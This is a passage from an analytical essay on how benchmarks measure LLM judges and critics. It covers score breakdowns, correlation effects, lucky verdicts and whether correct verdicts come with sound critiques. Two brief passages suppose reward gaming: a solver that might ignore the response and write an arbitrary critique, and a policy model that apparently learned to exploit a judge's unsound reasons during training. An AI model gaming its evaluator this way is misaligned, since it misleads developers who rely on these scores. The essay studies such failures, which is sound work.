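Critiques received lower grades as subtle errors became more common, and corrections failed most often on medium-quality responses, which have the most complex errors. Both results fit the annotators' categories, but partly because those categories already describe how hard an error is to find or correct.

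These averages leave out CriticEval's fourth level, the "correct" responses, where the ranking of judges changes:

| Judge | Low | Medium | High | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.39 | 8.08 | 7.86 | 6.07 |
| Claude Instant | 6.49 | 5.76 | 5.29 | 6.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.80 | 4.73 | 4.63 | 6.04 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 2.69 | 2.77 | 3.39 | 4.62 |

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo shrank from 3.35 points on medium-quality responses to 0.03 on correct ones, where Claude Instant overtook GPT-4. When a response has few faults or none, a judge that praises everything will often agree with the reference critique. GPT-4 may also have found faults that weren't there, though we can't confirm this from the grades alone. Lenient judges would therefore look better on a benchmark of mostly good responses and worse on one of mostly poor responses.

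### Why a narrow range of quality lowers a correlation

A correlation also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error. Let s be the standard deviation of quality among the responses and e the standard deviation of the judge's error. The correlation between the judge's scores and the true quality is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

With the judge's error held at one point, the correlation is 0.89 when the responses vary widely in quality (s = 2) and 0.45 when they are fairly similar (s = 0.5). Errors of that size easily hide small differences in quality.

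In CriticEval, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 63.5 with human scores across all responses. The correlation was lower within each quality level, at 53.6 for low-quality responses, 61.8 for medium, 50.0 for high and 16.8 for correct responses. The overall correlation is higher because it also includes the large differences between levels, which are easier to detect.

Correlations from different benchmarks are therefore comparable only if the benchmarks' responses vary in quality by about the same amount. The same is true of two tasks in one benchmark, so the low correlations on code could come partly from a narrower range of scores. Publishing the standard deviation of the key's scores would let readers check this. Reporting the judge's average error in points would also help, because in this model that error doesn't depend on the range of quality.

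### Easy and hard pairs

The gap in quality between two responses affects comparisons in a similar way. In CriticEval, the average both-order score was 39.73 on easy pairs (low against high quality) and 29.80 on hard ones (medium against high). A benchmark maker could therefore raise the average by about 10 points by using easy pairs instead of hard ones. Some pairs labeled easy probably aren't, though, because Lan and colleagues note that the three responses to a very simple or very difficult prompt may have similar scores.

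The mix of pairs can also change which judge wins:

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.1% | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47.9% | 40.9% | 43.8% |

These scores are for a set of 186 easy pairs and 264 hard ones. If more than about 70% of the pairs had been easy, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have scored higher overall. Its lead on the easy pairs is only six pairs, which could be luck, so a designer would need more pairs of each kind to know whether the ranking really reverses between easy and hard pairs.

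Hard pairs deserve less weight if the judge will only rank many texts, for the reasons Brocai and Becker gave.

### Which models wrote the responses, and which ones they fooled

Benchmark makers often look for responses that are difficult to judge, usually by checking which ones a model misjudges. This puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good judges each miss 200 of 1,000 wrong responses, including 100 that both miss. If the benchmark keeps only the 200 that the first judge missed, that judge scores 0% and the second scores 50%.

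Few benchmark makers would filter responses with a judge they plan to test, but filtering with a related model can have a weaker version of the same effect. For their 2023 benchmark, Luo and colleagues selected wrong answers that PaLM 2 gave often, and *JudgeBench* kept questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. Selecting difficult questions also lowers scores in general. When Luo and colleagues tested PaLM 2 models on questions they hadn't filtered for difficulty, the judges were less accurate on questions whose answers the models were less certain of.

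If only weak models write the responses, most of the errors are likely to be obvious, so even a poor judge can catch them and the gap between good and poor judges narrows. Such a test is also weak evidence of how a judge would do on a strong model's responses.

Lin and colleagues compared judges on responses from different models, including the judges' own. They found that strong models were better judges than weak ones, and that responses from weak models were easier to judge. Some weaker models judged a stronger model's responses nearly as well as the stronger model did, or better.

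The second finding is less certain because weak models give more wrong answers, and F1 rises with the share of wrong answers. The smallest Llama 2 chat model answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for GPT-4. If their responses in the benchmark have error rates close to these, flagging half of them at random would give an F1 of 57 on Llama's responses and 34 on GPT-4's. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured accuracy on equal numbers of right and wrong responses from each model. Their large PaLM 2 models were generally good at judging the responses of smaller ones. This result is better evidence that weak models' errors are easier to catch, although it comes from a single model family.

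The self-critique comparison used the same responses for each judge, so the share of wrong answers can't explain the result. A weaker judge could still have beaten the stronger one on F1 by flagging more responses. If the result holds up, the stronger model may have repeated its own mistakes, as Luo and colleagues suspected of PaLM 2 on TruthfulQA.

### What a designer should report

A designer can deal with most of these problems by publishing three breakdowns alongside the overall score:

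- **By task**, or by criterion where the judge has several to apply. Readers can then weight the results to match their own use. This works for accuracy, but a weighted average of correlations won't equal the correlation on the new mix.
- **By quality level**, with sound responses as a separate level. For pairs, the breakdown should be by the size of the gap between the two responses.
- **By the model that wrote the response**, along with each judge's score when responses from its own family are left out.

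Each breakdown should come with the number of items and the margin of error. The parts of ContextualJudgeBench have about 250 pairs each, so a score near 50% has a margin of about six points either way. Combining breakdowns quickly leaves too few items to be useful. For example, 3,000 items spread evenly over nine tasks, four quality levels and eight writers would give about ten per combination.

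Releasing every judge's verdict on every item would let others regroup the results in ways the designer hadn't considered. CriticEval's published examples already record the source, the quality level and the model that wrote the response, so adding the verdicts to records like these would take little work.

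## Does a correct verdict show that the written critique is sound?

Suppose a judge reads the razors response that answers 75 cents and writes: "Two packs hold four razors, so the response should have divided $6 by four. Each razor costs $1.50. Incorrect." The verdict is right, so a benchmark that checks only the verdict gives the judge full credit. But the critique gets the number of razors wrong and never mentions the free pack. Anyone who followed it would change the answer from 75 cents to $1.50, which is further from the correct answer of 25 cents.

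Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, measured how often a correct verdict comes with a poor critique. They had Qwen2.5 72B judge mathematics responses from Lin and colleagues' *CRITICBENCH*, and graduate students then read its critiques. The published percentages are consistent with 123 critiques, 100 of which gave the right verdict. Of those 100, 32 were low quality because they either missed the real error in a wrong response or claimed an error in a right one. A few of the 32 may deserve a better rating, since a response can reach the right answer through a faulty step.

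The students also rated 18 of the 23 critiques with wrong verdicts as high quality, but this is weak evidence that those critiques were sound, because the students checked only whether each one contradicted its own verdict. A critique that consistently defended a wrong answer would have passed.

### How a judge gets the verdict right by luck

In a single-response test, a judge can correctly pass a sound response without giving a reason, and can correctly reject a faulty one even if its reason is wrong. In a pairwise test, it needs to notice only one difference that favours the better response. If the correct response, which says 25 cents, also has a tidier layout, a judge that notices only the layout will still choose it.

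Luck helps under both protocols. Suppose a judge knows the real reason on 60% of items and tosses a coin on the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky. For any judge of this kind, lucky verdicts are as common as errors, so if its accuracy is a, the share of its correct verdicts that are lucky is

(1 − a) / a

Qwen's accuracy of 81% would give 23%, somewhat below the 32% that the students found.

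Both-order scoring removes half of the lucky verdicts in pairwise tests if the guesses are independent. The judge in the example would score 70%, and one in seven of its correct verdicts would be lucky. But swapping the order doesn't catch a judge that always prefers the tidier layout.

### Matching a critique against a reference

One way to grade the text is to compare it with a reference critique. Graders in CriticEval give the whole critique one grade. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, proposed a more detailed method called MetaCritique, which splits both critiques into atomic information units, the smallest statements that make sense on their own. GPT-4 does the splitting and then answers two kinds of question:

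- Is each unit in the judge's critique true? The share that are true is the precision.
- Does the judge's critique state or imply each unit in the reference? The share that it covers is the recall.

Here is the razors critique again, with one more statement added:

| Unit in the judge's critique | True? |
|---|---|
| The answer of 75 cents is wrong | Yes |
| The response subtracts the coupon correctly | Yes |
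| Two packs hold four razors | No |
| Each razor costs $1.50 | No |

| Unit in the reference critique | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The answer of 75 cents is wrong | Yes |
| The response charges for both packs | No |
| The second pack is free | No |
| The customer pays $2 after the coupon | No |
| Each razor costs 25 cents | No |

Precision is 50%, recall is 20% and F1 is 0.29, so the method exposes a bad critique that the label would hide.

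It also treats every unit as equally important, which can be unfair to short critiques. A judge that wrote only "75 cents is wrong because the second pack is free" would have identified the fault exactly. If GPT-4 counted just the two statements in that sentence as covered, recall would be 40% and F1 only 0.57. This may be why human-written critiques had a lower average F1 than GPT-3.5's in the published results (0.64 compared with 0.69). They had the highest precision (83%, compared with 81% for GPT-3.5) but averaged only 3.3 units, compared with 7.0 in the references.

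To validate the method, Sun and colleagues collected 100 questions with flawed answers, along with 100 critiques written by people and 200 by models. Two students labelled every unit, and a third resolved their disagreements. GPT-4 matched these labels on 85% to 89% of units, about as well as another student did on a sample. For critiques written by models, F1 scores based on GPT-4's labels had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with those based on the students' labels. When GPT-4 instead gave each critique a score from 1 to 7, the correlation was 0.38.

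That comparison favours MetaCritique because the students worked with the same GPT-4 references and the same units. It shows that GPT-4 can fill in the table about as well as people can, but not that the total reflects how good a critique is. A separate test gives more convincing evidence that it does. GPT-4 revised answers using two different critiques, and both GPT-4 and people tended to prefer the revision based on the critique with the higher F1.

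Sun and colleagues acknowledge that recall doesn't suit creative tasks, where a good critique may make different suggestions from the reference.

### Testing a critique by the corrected answer

A critique that identifies the free pack should help someone get to 25 cents. RealCritic uses this idea to evaluate a critique without grading its text. The judge goes through a response step by step, stops at the first error and writes a corrected answer. A program then checks the final result.

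The benchmark has 2,093 responses to questions from five mathematics sets and three multiple-choice sets, mostly in science. About half the responses are right, so a judge that changed nothing would score about 50%. When several models got a question wrong, the makers kept the strongest model's response because its more detailed reasoning gives the judge more to examine. When several got it right, they kept the weakest model's, which is more likely to contain a faulty step. The judge isn't penalized for pointing out such a step as long as its own final answer is right, which is an advantage over scoring whether it labels the response right or wrong.

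These are the average scores. "From scratch" means that the model answered the questions without seeing a response:

| Model | From scratch | After critiquing its own answer | After critiquing another model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
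| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |

Tang, Li and colleagues emphasise that only o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, improved its own answers. Part of that gain looks doubtful. On ARC, a set of school science questions, o1-mini scored 68% from scratch, 20 points below Llama 3.1 70B, and 88% after self-critique. It seems more likely that the scoring program failed to extract some of its first answers than that o1-mini performed so poorly on school science.

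The main objection to RealCritic is that a model good at solving problems can ignore the response, work out the answer itself and write any critique at all. Four of the six models would have scored higher by doing this, since they did better from scratch than when correcting another model's answer. RealCritic reports a human check for this problem, in which 98 of 100 outputs gave the critique first and then the correction, as required. But a model can write a critique first and then not use it in the correction. Testing for that would require changing or removing the critique and seeing whether the correction changed too.

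The overall score also mixes repairing wrong answers with leaving right ones alone. In an additional test, all the responses were wrong:

| Model | Half the responses wrong | All the responses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 58.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.2% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.8% | 41.5% |

The order reverses. If each model corrected wrong answers at the same rate in both tests, Llama must have made about 30% of the right answers in the mixed set wrong, compared with 20% for the mathematics version of Qwen. Someone who already knows that an answer is wrong might therefore prefer Llama's help, even though it scores the lowest of the three on the main test.

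### Giving the critique to a different model

Having one model write the critiques and another make the corrections deals with much of the objection. If the reviser stays the same, its ability to solve the problem can't explain why it does better with one set of critiques than another. Lan and colleagues ran this experiment on CriticEval with two revisers:

| Reviser | Source of the critique | Mathematics and code, pass rate | Other tasks, GPT-4's grade out of 10 |
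|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 20B | Llama 2 70B | 7.15% | 5.71 |
| InternLM2 20B | InternLM2 20B | 10.33% | 5.80 |
| InternLM2 20B | Human-checked reference | 50.50% | 7.48 |
| Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B | 5.33% | 5.54 |
| Llama 2 70B | InternLM2 20B | 12.47% | 6.32 |
| Llama 2 70B | Human-checked reference | 42.34% | 7.11 |

Both revisers did better with InternLM2's critiques than with Llama's, and far better with the reference critiques. This order supports Lan and colleagues' conclusion that higher-graded critiques are more useful.

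The size of the gains is harder to explain. In mathematics and code, Llama's critiques had an average grade of 2.24. The published figure for InternLM2's critiques is 7.53, but this can't be right, because its overall average of 6.03 implies a grade of about 5.0. On that estimate, using critiques graded 5.0 instead of 2.2 raised InternLM2's pass rate by 3 percentage points, and using the reference critiques, graded 8, raised it by another 40. Perhaps a critique does little to help correct mathematics until it identifies the exact error. The references may also have helped by revealing part of the official solution.

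Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested critiques in a more realistic setting, without access to official answers. In one part of their JETTS benchmark, a model answers a question, a judge rates and criticises the answer, and the model revises it up to nine times. The judge then picks the best version. Zhou and colleagues compared the result with two simpler methods: taking the model's first answer, and having the judge pick from ten separate answers. They divided the performance after revision by the performance of the better simpler method, so a ratio above 1 would mean that revision outperformed both.

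None of the six judges reached an average ratio of 1. Their averages ran from 0.94 to almost 1.00 across mathematics, code and instruction following. A ratio below 1 doesn't mean that the critiques made the first answers worse. Revision often beat one of the simpler methods, but never both. Comparing revision with the better of the two each time also pushes the average ratio slightly below 1, even if all three methods are equally good.

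The ratio is also a poor way to compare judges, because the better a judge is at picking answers, the higher the standard its critiques have to meet. Themis 8B had the best ratio for revision (0.996) but was the worst of the six at picking answers. SFR-Judge 70B was the best at picking answers and had a ratio of 0.951.

Zhou and colleagues also read over 100 of the revisions. Some judges gave high ratings to responses with real mistakes because the responses were easy to follow, while others complained about minor style issues in correct responses. A few of the resulting revisions turned a right answer into a wrong one. The judges were 2024 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so current judges may well give better advice.

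### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

Most pairwise tests have no corrected answer to check. Researchers can instead ask people why they preferred a response and see whether the judge gives the same reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, using HelpSteer3, a collection of response pairs with people's preferences and critiques.

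In one of their illustrations, a person compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution and prefers the first because the second contains historical inaccuracies. The judge also prefers the first, but writes that both are factually correct and that the first is better structured. It gets the point for its preference even though its critique is wrong about the inaccuracies that decided the person's choice.

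Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the judges' critiques with critiques written by people. By its assessment, unsound critiques accompanied 26% of its own correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from RM-R1 7B, a small model trained to judge. At the accuracies reported for HelpSteer3, the formula for lucky verdicts predicts 22% for Gemini and 24% for Claude. Luck could therefore account for many of the correct verdicts with unsound critiques, although Gemini may have judged its own critiques too leniently.

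The result was very different in mathematics. When a model solved a problem correctly, its working was almost always valid, because faulty working seldom leads to the right number. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that this does not hold for a choice between two responses, where faulty reasoning can more easily lead to the right answer.

They also found that wrong preferences almost always came with flawed critiques. This method was unlikely to produce any other result, since people wrote critiques supporting the response they preferred, and a judge's critique supporting the other response will rarely contain the same points.

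The human critiques made a large difference to the grading. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as sound or unsound and tested whether three models could do the same:

| Grader | Without the human critique | By matching its main points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

On its own, GPT-4o mini did much worse than a coin toss, most likely because it approved nearly every critique in a sample where most were unsound. The sample had only 49 critiques, so each one changes the score by about two percentage points, but the improvement is too large and too consistent to be luck.

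Critiques that resemble people's also seem to be slightly more useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter judges, one rewarded only for correct preferences and the other also for making the points that people made. Gemini 2.5 Pro then revised the same answers using each judge's critiques, and was told to change only what the critiques called for. With the second judge's critiques, 87% of programming tasks passed and 68% of mathematics answers were right, compared with 82% and 67% with the first judge's.

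### Judges with equal accuracy and different reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, counted how many of the reasons people gave for their judgments a judge also found. In one example, a user wants advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100, which people read as 100 characters. They gave four reasons for their judgment: the first response never names the game, exceeds the limit and uses hashtags, and the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

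OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response, as people did. o3 gave three of the four reasons, but o3-mini gave none of them. It praised the second response for its emoji and for a heading that describes the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking their length.

The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the reasons people gave. A perfect score was impossible because a judge could list only five reasons, each could match only one human reason, and some human lists had seven. Two careful people would also give different reasons, so the differences between judges are more informative than the 40% figure. For example, o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer reasons than o3, although their preferences were about equally accurate.

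Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found similar gaps among newer models. Gemini 3 Pro combined people's reviews of each HelpSteer3 pair into a reference critique and then checked whether the judges had found the decisive reasons. The last column is the prediction for a judge that either knows the reason or guesses:

| Judge | Correct preferences | Unsound critiques among those | Predicted from guessing |
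|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% | 25% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 37.9% | 31% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 35% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 34% |

The accuracies are within six points of each other, but the share of unsound critiques varies fivefold. With reasoning, GPT-5's share is so far below the prediction that most of its errors probably weren't failed guesses. They may instead be reasoned disagreements with the annotators. The share for RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge, is well above the prediction, which suggests that it often relies on features that only correlate with quality, such as length or layout.

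Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, at 5.6%, but it also wrote the references and did the grading. Lai and colleagues add that reasoning before the verdict reduces unsound critiques. That holds for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with reasoning on all three of the paper's test sets.

### What a check of the verdict leaves out

CriticEval's annotators sorted the faults in written critiques into types, which make it easier to see how much a verdict can miss:

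| Fault in the critique | Single response | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Misses an error | Yes | Yes |
| Gives no suggestion for repair, or a poor one | Yes | Yes |
| Calls correct content wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Contains errors of its own | Yes | Yes |
| Is correct but complicated | Yes | Yes |
| Is wordy, repetitive or irrelevant | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't properly compare the two responses | No | Yes |
| Prefers the wrong response | No | Yes |

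Missing an error or calling correct content wrong can lead to a wrong verdict, but a judge can do either and still get the label or preference right. In critiques of pairs, the most common fault was failing to compare the responses properly, which a preference can't reveal. Missed errors and false statements usually lowered GPT-4's grades.

A sound comparison can also leave out what a user most needs to know. If both razor responses overlook the free pack and one also makes an arithmetic slip, a judge can correctly prefer the other and give the slip as its reason. A user who reads that critique won't learn that both prices are wrong. Leaving out the shared error doesn't make the comparison unsound, but it would be a failure in a critique of a single response, so single-response critique is the better test of whether a judge can give useful feedback.

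Unsound reasons may matter most when developers use the judge for training. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, once with Qwen3 14B as the judge and once with RRM-32B. The two judges had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks, and the model's rewards rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests, however, the model's performance kept improving when Qwen3 14B was the judge but collapsed when RRM-32B was. The model may have learned to exploit RRM-32B's unsound reasons, but the two judges differ in many ways, and this is only one pair.

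If a benchmark's makers planted the flaw in a response, they can require the judge to identify the flaw's location and type as well as the better response, as RankJudge does. For other responses, people could read a random sample of the critiques that accompanied correct verdicts. A sample of 100 would estimate the share of unsound critiques to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a judge like GPT-5 from one like RRM-32B.
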